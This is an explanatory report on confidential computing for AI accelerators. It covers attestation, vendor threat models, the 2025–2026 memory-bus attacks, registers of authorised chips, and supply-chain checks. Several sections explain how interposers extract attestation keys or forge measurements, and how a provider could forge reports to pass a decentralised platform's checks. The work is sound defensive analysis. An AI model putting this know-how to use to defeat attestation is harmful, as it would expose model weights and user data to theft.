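# Supply chain security and hardware provenance for AI accelerators in confidential computing

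## What attestation proves about a chip and what it leaves out

Confidential computing lets people run software on a machine that someone else controls without letting that person read or change the data being processed. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or a network, but a processor has to decrypt data before computing with it, and whoever controls the machine can then copy it. Confidential computing uses features built into the chip to prevent this. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) takes the usual definition from an industry body, the Confidential Computing Consortium, which defines it as the protection of data in use "by performing computation in a hardware-based attested ...". "Attested" means that the chip has to give a remote party a signed statement proving what it is and what it is running before that party sends it anything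 secret. How far that statement can be trusted depends on where the chip came from, who has handled it and who holds it now. The verifiable record of those facts is the chip's provenance.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* identifies three parties typically involved in running an AI model: the owner of the model, the owner of the data that goes into it, and the service provider whose computers do the work. Without special protection, the service provider can read the prompts, the generated text and the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), because they are unencrypted in the server's memory and on its internal links (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*). Training and fine-tuning data are exposed in the same way.

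AI companies have mostly dealt with this by keeping their weights on their own servers and selling access over the internet, so customers must send them their data. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its design for confidential deployments describes this as a compromise between competing security interests and proposes a different arrangement. The AI company sends the encrypted model to the customer's servers, where only an attested environment can decrypt it. This hides the weights from the customer and the prompts from the AI company.

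The performance overhead of confidential computing is now low enough for routine use. Asad and Grunseid, of Confidential.ai, measured a throughput loss of about 1–3% for well-configured inference on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, compared with 30–40% for badly configured software and 10–13% for training on eight GPUs. They assumed the security guarantee holds and measured only its effect on performance. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists three supported generations of its chips (Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin) and users including Apple, Dell and SpaceXAI.

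### How an accelerator joins a confidential virtual machine

An accelerator is a chip built for AI workloads, such as a data-centre GPU. The host is the server, including its CPUs, that the accelerators plug into. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor or accelerator that hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operator's software. It keeps its contents secret, detects tampering with them, and can attest to what it has loaded.

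The most important kind of TEE for AI is the confidential virtual machine. Cloud companies use a program called a hypervisor to divide a server into virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. The hypervisor can normally read the memory of every machine it runs, but a confidential virtual machine runs entirely inside a TEE, with its memory encrypted. Intel's version is called Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) explains that each confidential virtual machine gets its own temporary key, and that circuitry on the processor encrypts data on its way out to memory.

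A GPU cannot offer this protection alone. It has to join a confidential virtual machine on the host's CPU, and there are two obstacles. The virtual machine's private memory is closed to attached devices, and the link between CPU and GPU (PCIe) runs through territory that the operator controls. NVIDIA's solution works in this order:

1. The operator switches the GPU into confidential mode, a setting that takes effect at the next reset.
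2. As the GPU starts, security processors on the chip check NVIDIA's signature on each piece of firmware before running it.
3. A firewall on the GPU cuts the host off from most of its control registers and from a protected region of its memory.
4. The driver inside the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU agree on secret keys, using a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which lets two parties arrive at a shared secret over a line that others can read.
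5. The virtual machine asks the GPU for an attestation report and checks it. Only if the check succeeds may programs run on the GPU.

Data then moves between the virtual machine and the GPU through a staging area in ordinary memory. The host can read this area, but the area holds only encrypted data. Newer CPUs and Blackwell GPUs can encrypt the link itself and skip the staging area. When the virtual machine shuts down, the GPU wipes its memory and destroys the keys.

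Gu and colleagues tested the firewall on an H100, a Hopper GPU, by reading every address in the register space that the host can reach. The share of reads that returned a value fell from 7.94% in normal mode to 0.02% in confidential mode, where nearly all the rest returned zero. The host could still read 1,042 fields, and NVIDIA has not published what they do. The H100 relies on access control rather than encryption to protect the memory inside its package, because its designers judged that nobody would realistically cut the package open and probe it.

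### One attestation, from challenge to key

Attestation is how a chip proves to a remote party what it is and what software it has loaded. The chip produces a signed statement called an attestation report (Intel's term is "quote"), which a party or program called the verifier checks. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes a case in which an AI company has shipped an encrypted model to a customer's data centre. The company has left the decryption key with a key service, along with a policy that specifies which software, on which kind of hardware, may receive the key.

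The verifier first sends a fresh random number, or nonce. A program inside the confidential virtual machine then gathers evidence about the CPU, the GPU and the virtual machine's own software, all of it bound to that nonce. An attacker cannot reuse an old report because it would be bound to a different nonce. The evidence should cover both chips. Intel advises against attesting the GPU alone because the CPU's TEE establishes trust in the GPU and manages the data flowing to it.

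Most of the evidence consists of measurements. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint of a piece of firmware, software or configuration that changes completely if the original changes at all. Where several components load one after another, the chip folds them into a single register. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* gives the rule:

$$MR_{\text{new}} = \text{hash}\big(MR_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \text{hash}(\text{measured data})\big)$$

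To record a new component, the chip joins the component's fingerprint to the register's old value and hashes the two together. The final value therefore depends on every component and the order in which they loaded, and nobody can practically produce the same value any other way. A routine firmware update also changes the value, which makes more work for whoever maintains the policy. An H100's report contains 64 such measurement records.

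The security of the report's signature depends on the attestation key, a secret key that the manufacturer has certified. An Intel processor derives one key from secrets fused into the silicon and uses it to certify a second, which signs the report. AMD's security processor signs with a key specific to the chip. An NVIDIA GPU has an identity key burned in at manufacture and uses it to certify an attestation key that it derives at startup.

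The verifier confirms that the key belongs to a real chip by following a chain of certificates. Each certificate states that a public key belongs to a particular device or organisation, and is signed by the next authority up. Gu and colleagues trace five certificates for an NVIDIA GPU: one each for the attestation key, the individual device, the authority that provisioned it and the chip model, plus NVIDIA's root certificate, which NVIDIA signs itself. The verifier replaces the root certificate supplied by the driver with its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false root and a whole false chain beneath it. It also checks with an NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any certificate in the chain.

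A genuine chip can run outdated firmware and sign an accurate report of it, so a valid signature is not enough. The verifier also downloads the manufacturer's reference values, a signed list of the measurements that approved versions should produce, and compares them with the report line by line. Tom's Hardware covered a flaw in AMD's server processors, made public in April 2026, that AMD repaired with new firmware. A verifier can tell a repaired machine from a vulnerable one only by the version information in the attestation report.

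If everything matches, the last step is to release the model key. The key service checks the requester's identity and the verifier's result, then sends the key over a secure channel into the confidential virtual machine, which decrypts the weights inside protected memory. According to NVIDIA, the verifier rejects stale evidence, unexpected firmware or guest software, disabled security features, revoked certificates and unapproved GPU settings. These checks cover the state of the chip and its software, but not who has physical access to the chip.

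### Genuine, unaltered, and in whose hands

Anyone about to entrust a model or a medical record to a remote chip has reason to ask whether the chip is genuine, whether anyone has altered it, and who physically has it. These questions are easy to confuse, and vendors' language encourages the confusion. NVIDIA promises "absolute trust" in GPU infrastructure on the page that introduces its attestation services, but its specific claim is only that attestation proves the hardware is genuine and its firmware is authentic.

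Attestation proves that a GPU is genuine, provided that the secret fused into the chip has stayed there. A counterfeit GPU, or a program imitating one, has no such secret and no certificate leading up to the manufacturer's root, so it cannot produce an acceptable signature. In 2025, researchers with physical access to Intel servers recovered attestation keys, although Google Cloud's documentation describes the processor's private key as impossible to extract.

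Attestation only partly establishes whether anyone has altered the chip. The measurements cover firmware, configuration and, on NVIDIA's GPUs, certain security fuses set at the factory, so they would expose an attacker who loaded modified firmware or switched off a protection. They do not cover the circuit board, the memory modules or the wiring. An interposer, a small board that sits between a memory module and its socket and records or changes the signals passing through, alters no firmware and so need not change any measurement. The GPU mechanisms that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe are the fused key and the signature check on firmware. A probe on the server's memory affects neither, though their paper says that hardware vendors give buyers ways to detect any meaningful modification during shipping.

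A standard attestation report contains nothing about who has custody of the chip. It covers the processor model, the version of its microcode (its internal low-level software) and the state at launch, but gives no evidence of location. *Mind the Gap*, by Flashbots, a company that runs confidential virtual machines for cryptocurrency trading, points out that a processor in a guarded data centre and the same processor in somebody's garage produce identical attestations. A fresh nonce does not prevent a relay attack, where the attacker passes off one machine's report as evidence about another. The attacker can forward the challenge to the genuine machine and return the answer.

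Google Cloud notes that the certificates for Intel and AMD hardware come with evidence tying them to a specific physical processor. A verifier could use that evidence to look up which building the chip is in and who owns it, but only with records from outside the attestation.

### What the vendors' threat models exclude

Custody matters partly because the makers of TEEs do not promise protection against an attacker who has tools and time alone with the server. The threat models of both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, which define the attackers each product is designed to resist, exclude those who tamper with the hardware of a running machine.

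The first of 2025's key extractions hit SGX, the older Intel TEE technology that also signs reports for TDX. Intel (2025) responded that its memory encryption provides limited confidentiality and "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities", so someone at the memory bus may be able to change data or restore old data without the processor detecting it. Intel declined to list the attacks in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. When researchers extended the work to newer servers, Intel kept the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP and that it plans no mitigations.

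AMD's slide deck *SEV-SNP Overview* (Singh) does include "offline" physical attacks among those that SEV-SNP should prevent. Its example is a cold-boot attack, in which a thief reads memory modules after cutting the power, and memory encryption protects against this. AMD has also, at least once, issued fixes for an attack outside the threat model. *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, also from AMD, describes that attack, which requires physical access. AMD issued the fixes in December 2025, but operators cannot count on it to fix other attacks outside the threat model.

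NVIDIA's documents are harder to reconcile. The white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur puts "basic physical attacks" in scope and "sophisticated" ones out, and sets the goal that interposers on PCIe and DDR memory should leak neither data nor code. The GPU encrypts PCIe traffic, so NVIDIA can take responsibility for that part of the goal. But DDR is the host's memory, and the paper leaves its protection to the CPU vendors, who disclaim protection against such interposers. NVIDIA's more recent *Trust & Threat Model* lists physical attack, without qualification, among the things its confidential virtual machines do not protect against. The later, narrower statement is the safer one to rely on.

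### Who runs the workload, the host and the building

If the chip cannot defend itself against the people who can touch it, the relying party has to know who they are. Flashbots separates three roles. One party runs the workload inside the confidential virtual machine. Another manages the host software, including the hypervisor. The hardware provider owns the server and the data centre around it. These may be one company or three, and common arrangements divide them differently:

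| Arrangement | Runs the workload | Manages the host software | Owns the hardware and building |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company using its own servers | The company | The company | The company |
| A customer renting from a large cloud | The customer | The cloud provider | The cloud provider |
| An AI company's model in a customer's data centre | The AI company, through the software image it supplies | The customer or its contractor | The customer |
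| Confidential bare metal | The AI company | The AI company | An infrastructure provider |

The missing evidence about custody does little harm in the first two cases. A business that rents from Google knows whose building its data is in, has a contract, and can sue. But Flashbots' own users are trading rivals who often know one another only by pseudonyms and have no contract. The problem also arises outside cryptocurrency. Flashbots gives the example of health institutes that pool patient records to train a model and must keep the work within one jurisdiction.

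NVIDIA's *Primary Roles* divides the parties differently, into model provider, data owner, platform operator and supplier of the confidential-computing software. This division suits a company negotiating a deployment, but it combines managing the host and possessing the hardware into one role, "platform operator". Under NVIDIA's trust model, that operator has no access to unencrypted weights or model keys, but the system is not meant to protect against physical attacks. The AI company must therefore trust the operator, and anyone else who can reach the server, not to tamper with the hardware.

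According to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), NVIDIA launched confidential bare metal on 21 October so that developers of frontier models could run sensitive workloads on dedicated servers belonging to cloud companies and other businesses. The AI company operates and verifies the environment itself, without relying on the infrastructure provider's software, but the provider still controls physical access to the servers. Intel advises relying parties to understand how the platforms they trust are physically protected, and suggests that owners help by identifying which platform certificates are theirs. Owners can do this more formally with an ownership endorsement, a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named operator.

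## Why one extracted key makes the origin of every chip matter

A verifier needs to consider who has had custody of a chip, because its attestation key may have been extracted. In the autumn of 2025, two research teams published three attacks on server processors, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, which showed that keys can be extracted from Intel's chips. All three attacks require someone to open the server and fit an interposer on the memory bus, the wires between the processor and its memory modules. Once that person has the key, they can sign attestation reports on any computer, without the server.

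### What server memory encryption leaves out

Intel and AMD server processors encrypt memory deterministically. The encrypted value $C$ depends on the key $K$, the address $a$ and the data $P$, and on nothing else:

$$C = E_K(a, P)$$

If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the same encrypted value crosses the bus twice. An observer cannot simply decrypt that value but can recognise it, which can be enough to work out data that takes only a few different values. Intel describes WireTap as building a dictionary that matches encrypted values to plain ones.

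The encryption also lacks freshness, a guarantee that memory holds the latest value written to it. Old encrypted data still decrypts correctly, so an attacker who can restore it, or block the write that would replace it, can make the processor use stale values.

Intel's older SGX design for PCs was stronger than its server design. In their poster *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain that SGX on PCs avoided deterministic encryption but supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory. Servers needed far more, so Intel raised the limit to 1 TB, but in doing so gave up the protections against altered and replayed data.

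### The three attacks of 2025 and their successor

The table compares the 2025 attacks with DDRop, which followed in September 2026. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory.

| Attack | Memory | Processors attacked | Cost of equipment | What the attacker obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Intel (SGX) | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Intel (SGX), AMD (SEV-SNP) | Under €50 | Access to protected memory, which on Intel puts attestation keys within reach |
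| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Intel (SGX, TDX), AMD (SEV-SNP) | Under $1,000 | An Intel key that certifies attestation keys; on AMD, a signing key from inside a confidential virtual machine |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Intel (SGX, TDX), AMD (SEV-SNP) | $159 | On TDX, a genuine report with a forged measurement |

WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only reads traffic on the bus. SecurityWeek reported that the team built its interposer from second-hand electronics and used it to break SGX's attestation mechanism. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an interposer that behaves normally until the attacker flips a switch, then redirects protected addresses to memory the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). Intel and AMD had already issued software fixes for BadRAM, a 2024 attack from the same group. KU Leuven attributes Battering RAM's success to the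 hardware design underneath those fixes and warns that the attack leaves no trace.

Both attacks applied to an older generation of Intel servers, so a verifier could avoid them by accepting only newer machines. TEE.fail removed that option within about a month. Members of the WireTap team and one new colleague adapted the method to DDR5 and then-current processors. Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and its Xeon 6 as affected.

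TEE.fail recovered the key that Intel machines use to certify their attestation keys. With it, Chuang and colleagues could certify attestation keys of their own and then sign any SGX or TDX report without running a TEE. They took the key from a machine with the status "UpToDate", which Intel's attestation system gives to machines with every current security update. The forged reports passed at this level, the highest level of trust a verifier can require.

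The result on AMD was narrower. AMD's newest processors hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but an attacker with access to the memory bus can still see it. The researchers used this to recover a signing key from ordinary cryptographic software running inside a confidential virtual machine. The attack breaks the workload's confidentiality but does not expose the key the AMD chip uses to sign its attestation reports, so the argument that any certified chip could be used to forge attestations rests mainly on the Intel results.

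People who build on TEEs had often dismissed attacks of this kind as laboratory work. Earlier research put the cost of a memory-bus setup at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues reduced it to an amount a hobbyist could afford. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, relays an estimate that the attack takes three minutes and notes that the attacker must also have compromised the operating system's kernel. That requirement is a real obstacle for an outsider, but not for the server's owner, who already controls the kernel.

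### Forging a report without stealing a key

The 2025 interposers for DDR5 had to slow the memory bus down, which made them easier to notice. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built one that runs at full speed, takes minutes to install and drops chosen writes to memory, so the processor keeps using the old contents. After installation, the attacker works entirely in software, without returning to the building.

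On Intel TDX, the team used the missing writes to break the separation between virtual machines. In one experiment, they switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory unencrypted and then restored the original state. Each attempt to switch modes had a 50% chance of success, and the victim's attestation status did not change. In another experiment, they started a virtual machine and overwrote its launch measurement with that of a trusted workload. When this machine requested an attestation report, the processor signed one containing the forged measurement.

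No key leaves the chip in this second experiment, so the forged report has to come from a machine with an interposer inside, whereas a stolen key works anywhere. A remote verifier cannot tell the two attacks apart, because in both cases it receives a false description of the software with a valid signature from a genuine, fully updated chip. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) also reported that the team was releasing its board designs and attack code, so repeating the work will take less skill than the original did.

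### Accelerators as a target

None of these attacks extracted an accelerator's own attestation key. A data-centre GPU such as the H100 has no memory socket where an attacker could fit an interposer. Its memory chips sit beside the processor in one sealed package, and the connections between them never reach the circuit board. An attacker would have to open the package and probe it without destroying it, which takes different equipment and skills. An attacker who succeeded could gain more, though, because the H100 does not encrypt this memory.

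The closest published result on GPU memory is a software attack. *GPUBreach* (2026) uses Rowhammer, which disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing their neighbours, to gain control of a workstation GPU's memory. The attacking program then searched for the private key of another program on the same GPU. The key stayed in memory for less than a millisecond at a time, and the attack recovered all of it in 44 of 1,000 attempts. The key belonged to an application, and the experiment did not target a data-centre GPU in confidential mode, so it provides little evidence about whether an NVIDIA attestation key is safe.

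The lack of a public attack is weak evidence that NVIDIA's system is safe. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. Outsiders are slow to find flaws in such systems.

An attacker may not need the GPU's key. The host's memory is ordinary DDR5, and if the attacker can forge the CPU's attestation report, the confidential virtual machine that is supposed to guard the GPU may not exist. Chuang and colleagues ran GPU workloads without TEE protection and still passed NVIDIA's attestation by using a report from a GPU in a different computer. For now, an AI company that wants to protect model weights on accelerators has to worry first about who can reach the CPU's memory sockets.

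### From one key to every chip

These results turn the custody of a single server into a problem for everyone who accepts reports from that type of server. The argument goes as follows:

1. By default, a verifier accepts any chip that the manufacturer has certified and has not revoked. Ownership and location play no part in the decision.
2. Whoever extracts the key of one such chip can sign a report about any machine, anywhere, running any software. A nonce does not help, because the forger signs a new report for each challenge.
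3. The forged report carries a valid signature and shows the latest firmware. Nothing about it alerts the manufacturer, which therefore has no reason to revoke the certificate.
4. The verifier cannot catch the forger by reading reports more carefully. It can only refuse chips that a forger might have had in their hands, which means accepting only chips whose custody it knows.

A register of authorised chips protects against key extraction because a stolen key can sign only as the chip it came from. The manufacturer's certificate ties the key to that processor, and the attacker cannot obtain a certificate for another. Someone who buys a server and extracts its key can impersonate that server until the certificate expires, but a verifier that checks the register will not find the server's chip listed. To pass the check, the attacker must gain access to a listed chip or persuade the operator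 to add one.

The claim that nothing triggers revocation holds only if the attacker is discreet. If a forger sold copies of a key, the same chip might seem to be running in several countries at once, and someone comparing records could notice. A forger who used the key only a few times, to collect the weights of a few models, would not leave such conflicting records.

Manufacturers have dealt with leaked keys before. *SGX.fail* describes how Intel designed SGX to recover from a compromise by combining microcode updates with a way to renew trust in the repaired machines. Verifiers could then require the repaired version and reject machines that still had the flaw. This doesn't work against TEE.fail because no such repair exists. Even fully updated machines are vulnerable, so requiring the latest version would not exclude an attacker.

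### How the odds depend on the size of the register

Some invented numbers show how much a register changes. They illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates of real attack rates.

Suppose first that a verifier accepts any genuine chip. An attacker can buy one, so it is practically certain that at least one accepted chip is in hostile hands. Guards and cameras at the data centre don't prevent this, because the attacker never goes there.

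Now suppose that the verifier accepts only $N$ chips, all in guarded buildings, and that each has a probability $p$ of suffering a successful physical attack in a given year. If the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^N$$

With 5,000 chips and a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 for each, $P$ is about 5%. With 50,000 chips it is about 39%. The table shows $P$ for other values.

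| Chips accepted | Yearly risk per chip: 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 5,000 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 50,000 | 5% | 39% | 99% |

Cutting the register to a tenth of its size helps about as much as making each chip ten times harder to attack, and it is probably cheaper. An operator with 50,000 chips can keep a short register of those allowed to receive the key to its most valuable model, and a longer one for everything else. Risk also accumulates over time. The 5,000 chips that together carry a 5% risk in any one year carry a risk of about 22% over five years.

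Real attacks would cluster, because a technician who can open one server in a hall can probably open the one next to it. For the same average risk, clustering makes a year without an attack more likely and a bad year much worse.

The damage from a single compromised chip also depends on what data it receives. Every server that runs a model needs the model's weights, so one forged report is enough to leak all of them. User prompts are spread across the fleet, so a rogue machine receives only some of them. A register with a 5% yearly risk might be acceptable for prompts but not for the weights of a frontier model.

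A chip can also be compromised before it reaches the data centre. De Meulemeester and colleagues list tampering in transit among the ways to plant an interposer, along with rogue technicians and government-compelled access. If somebody extracts a chip's key in a warehouse before delivery, the operator enters an already compromised chip in the register, and guarding it afterwards does not undo the theft.

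### When the operator is the attacker

Provenance does not stop an operator from attacking its own chips, and critics can fairly point out that confidential computing was invented for this case. Cloud providers sell confidential computing as protection from themselves, but a customer who must first establish that the hardware is in the provider's guarded building still has to trust the provider.

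A register greatly reduces the trust required but doesn't eliminate it. Users have to trust a named company and its staff, which can face consequences, rather than every person who has ever held a certified chip. The value of this reduction depends on the adversary. A hospital that rents servers from a large cloud mostly fears outside criminals and the occasional dishonest employee. An AI company that ships its weights to a customer's data centre may fear the customer, and a record proving that the server is in the customer's building only confirms that the customer could open it. Provenance then has to be combined with other measures, such as locked racks controlled by a third party, inspections, or a decision not to ship the best models.

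Operators can also attack using only software. Fabricked, the April 2026 flaw in AMD's processors, let a malicious cloud provider forge attestation reports this way. Tom's Hardware reported that it also let the provider turn on debug mode in a customer's virtual machine after attestation had succeeded.

XCA, the research project behind Fabricked, followed it in September with *Mior* (2026), another software-only attack, which leaves critical memory protections switched off and lets the hypervisor forge valid reports. Locks and cameras do not stop either attack, but firmware updates can. AMD gave Fabricked an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities and released updates for three generations of processors, which it did not do for the physical attacks, so a verifier can refuse machines without the Fabricked update. A verifier needs both an operator's register and a minimum firmware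 version, because they deal with different attackers.

### When a contract with a large cloud seems enough

A well-known cloud provider would not want to be caught physically tampering with hardware in its own data centre, so its customers might reasonably ask why this matters to them. Chuang and colleagues note that server TEEs were designed for this setting, in which the operator is responsible for physical security.

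For many customers, a contract with the cloud provider probably covers most of the risk, but the verifier still has to establish that an attestation report came from that provider's hardware. Suppose a key service holds a model's decryption key and receives a request with a valid attestation report. If the service accepts reports from any genuine Intel processor, the request could come from the cloud provider or from a stranger with a stolen attestation key, and the contract binds only the provider.

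SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises July 2026 research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which adds attestation to the protocol that encrypts ordinary web traffic. Sardar's team found that an attacker could divert a connection meant for a legitimate server to a compromised machine without the client noticing. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented this relay attack. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp.

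A customer with a contract should therefore ask for a way to recognise the provider's chips. The platform certificates that Intel wants owners to identify would let a relying party link the provider named in the contract to the processor in the attestation report.

### When better hardware might close the hole

If the weakness lies in memory encryption, a better design could remove it, and a register of chips would be an expensive solution to a temporary problem. The older SGX shows that stronger memory protection is possible at a small scale. According to Chuang and colleagues, extending it to a terabyte without losing too much speed or capacity still requires research.

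Intel told the researchers that no microcode update can change the memory encryption engine in current processors. As additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, it recommends an optional setting called cryptographic integrity, available on fifth-generation Xeon and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores. DDRop found that this setting stops an attacker from tampering with someone else's virtual machine, which blocks the debug-mode attack. However, attackers can still falsify the measurement of a virtual machine they started themselves, and remote verifiers have the most reason to fear this kind of forgery.

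Intel had some warning of attacks like DDRop. In its October 2025 statement, it acknowledged that Fortanix, a security company, had separately described a potential attack using an interposer that could replay old data. DDRop has much the same effect, because it stops new data from arriving.

AMD has said it plans no mitigations for TEE.fail, though it is working on physical protection for other products. Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, reported in November that the company is building protection into the back of the silicon in its programmable chips. The report does not cover the server processors that run SEV-SNP. Shielding the silicon would also leave the wires to the memory modules exposed, and WireTap, Battering RAM, TEE.fail and DDRop all exploited those wires.

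Even if a manufacturer releases a processor with fresh, non-deterministic memory encryption next year, a verifier would benefit only once it rejected every older model. Operators with data centres full of older servers would have strong reasons to object. Until they retire those machines, they need to know where each one is.

### What the affected services changed

The services that TEE.fail broke had mostly relied on attestation so that users would not have to trust the operators. BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, uses TDX to keep its operators from exploiting users' orders. TEE.fail showed that a malicious operator could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and trade ahead of users without being detected. It also defeated dstack, a toolkit associated with the Phala network for running applications in TDX, and two applications built on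 dstack, including a front end for a language model.

Secret Network, a blockchain that runs its programs inside SGX to keep their data private, had the most to lose from the compromise of a single machine because all of its validators, the computers that process transactions, share one master key. Chuang and colleagues could have used a forged report to join as a validator. Instead, they extracted a node's private key directly from its protected memory, which gave them the master key and access to the whole network's private data. Better signature checks would not have prevented this, because the node was genuine and authorized to participate. A network in which every machine holds the master key has to restrict who may operate one.

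The researchers recommend restricting which machines can receive secrets. Users could list the specific CPUs they know to be in physically secure places and deny secrets to all others. A looser version accepts any machine that can prove it is in a reputable cloud. The researchers observed that, after the disclosure, TEE services appeared to be moving towards location checks and several blockchain projects were implementing one or both approaches.

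Phala's network once invited anyone with the right processor to take part. Phala has since adopted a scheme called Proof-of-Cloud, which ties each server to a unique hardware identity and lets outsiders check that workloads run only on listed CPUs in verified data centres. Phala says it made the change because attestation identifies the software on a machine but not the machine's location or who has physical access to it. It also promises to detect and revoke hardware that someone has compromised or moved, and names Secret Network among the projects it is working with.

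### Designs that claim to need no trust in the owner

Not everyone has moved in that direction. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes Targon, a commercial platform that rents out computing power from machines whose providers are anonymous and unverified by design. The paper comes from Manifold Labs, which runs the platform, and Intel. Targon's appeal is cost, since large clouds charge a premium for confidential computing and a network open to anyone with suitable GPUs can undercut them.

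The platform extensively checks machines it does not trust. Each provider downloads an encrypted virtual machine, and a key service releases the disk key only after the machine's measurements match the expected ones. The service then binds the virtual machine to the provider's IP address so that nobody can copy it to another site. The machine must attest again about every 72 minutes with a fresh nonce, and it places the GPU's attestation report inside the CPU's report so that one signature covers both.

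All of these checks depend on the CPU's signature. The paper's threat model gives the attacker "full physical control of the host machine" but assumes that the attacker cannot forge attestation signatures. TEE.fail showed that physical control can make this forgery possible on the same hardware. The paper recommends fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, and Intel's announcement about TEE.fail covers both. The paper appeared nine months after that announcement but does not cite the attack.

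A provider with an extracted key could probably pass every check. It could run the virtual machine honestly once, note the measurements and copy them into forged reports, signing a new report for each new nonce. The internet address would match because it is the provider's own. For the GPU, the provider could borrow a report from a genuine card, as Chuang and colleagues did. The key service would then release the disk key to an unprotected computer, and customers' models and data would go there too.

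The design still offers some protection against a provider who controls only the software, or who would not bother to open a server to get a small customer's data. It is poorly suited to model weights worth many times the price of an interposer. A list of known chips and the buildings that house them would reduce the risk, but Manifold Labs would have to identify its providers, and the platform is cheap because it accepts anonymous hardware.

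## Checking chips between the factory and the rack

A register of authorised chips neither prevents nor detects tampering with a listed chip before delivery. Many parties handle a server on its way to a data centre, and the operator has to decide how much of that journey it can check.

*Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Boyens, Brown and colleagues, 2022), written for NIST, the US standards agency, describes a procedure for receiving new machines. According to the paper, most organisations inspect only a machine's visible state and accept its history without checking it.

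Someone with access to a server in transit can add a part, replace a part with a look-alike, or copy a secret key. Added and replaced parts leave physical evidence that an inspection may find, but copying a key may leave none. An attacker can fit an interposer, extract the processor's key, remove the interposer and reseal the box, and the server will pass every test on arrival. The operator can check for this attack only by reviewing the record of who held the server and for how long.

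### What could go wrong at each stage

The table follows a server with accelerators from the design of its chips to the rack.

| Stage | What someone could do | Who could do it | What might show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Hide circuitry that leaks keys or weakens a protection | The designer, or a supplier of licensed design blocks | Outside review of the design |
| Fabrication | Change the circuitry from the design | The foundry | Layer-by-layer imaging of sample chips |
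| Loading of identity keys | Keep copies of keys, or certify a false chip | Staff at the provisioning facility | Audits of the facility; nothing on the chip |
| Packaging and testing | Swap or alter chips | Packaging and test contractors | Attestation exposes a fake; imaging may expose an alteration |
| Board and server assembly | Add parts, fit look-alikes, load altered firmware | The assembly contractor | Board images; firmware measurements |
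| Freight | Fit an interposer, rewrite firmware, extract a key | Carriers, warehouse staff, governments | Broken seals, gaps in tracking, inspection of the open case; nothing on the server shows a copied key |
| Distributor | Do any of the above, or sell used and counterfeit parts as new | Reseller's staff, earlier owners | The component list signed at the factory |
| Receipt and installation | Fit an interposer after the checks | Technicians and contractors | Two-person working, cameras, case sensors |

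According to Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an essay on supply chains for secure chips, as many as ten parties may gain access to a chip during packaging, testing and the other steps before delivery. NLnet's *Silicon verification*, a project page from a foundation that funds open technology, describes wafers crossing the globe several times after they leave the foundry. A trusted domestic foundry would therefore protect chips for only part of their journey to the buyer.

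Stealing keys while they are being put into chips could do more damage than using an interposer. In key injection, a common method, equipment outside the chip generates the secret and burns it into fuses, so whoever runs the equipment can keep a copy. Flashbots gives Intel's SGX provisioning secret as an example. A thief could obtain copies for every chip that passed through the facility. NVIDIA has a separate certificate authority at each manufacturing facility for the switch trays in its systems. If one facility is breached, a verifier should be able to reject its output and still accept the rest.

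Industry specifications have largely excluded these problems or assumed that they don't arise. *Common Security Threats v1.0* (Edery, King and colleagues, 2020) is a threat list for the Open Compute Project, which publishes shared designs for data-centre hardware. It covers an attacker who clips a device onto a firmware chip and rewrites the firmware, because a signature check or attestation should catch the change at the next start. It assumes that the site is secure enough to prevent changes to the circuit board, and that the factory is secure enough to prevent false identities from being loaded at manufacture. It excludes end-to-end supply-chain attacks and interference with traffic between components on the board. The memory-bus attacks of 2025 exploited that traffic. A buyer who wants assurance on these points has to ask for it separately.

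### Component lists signed at the factory

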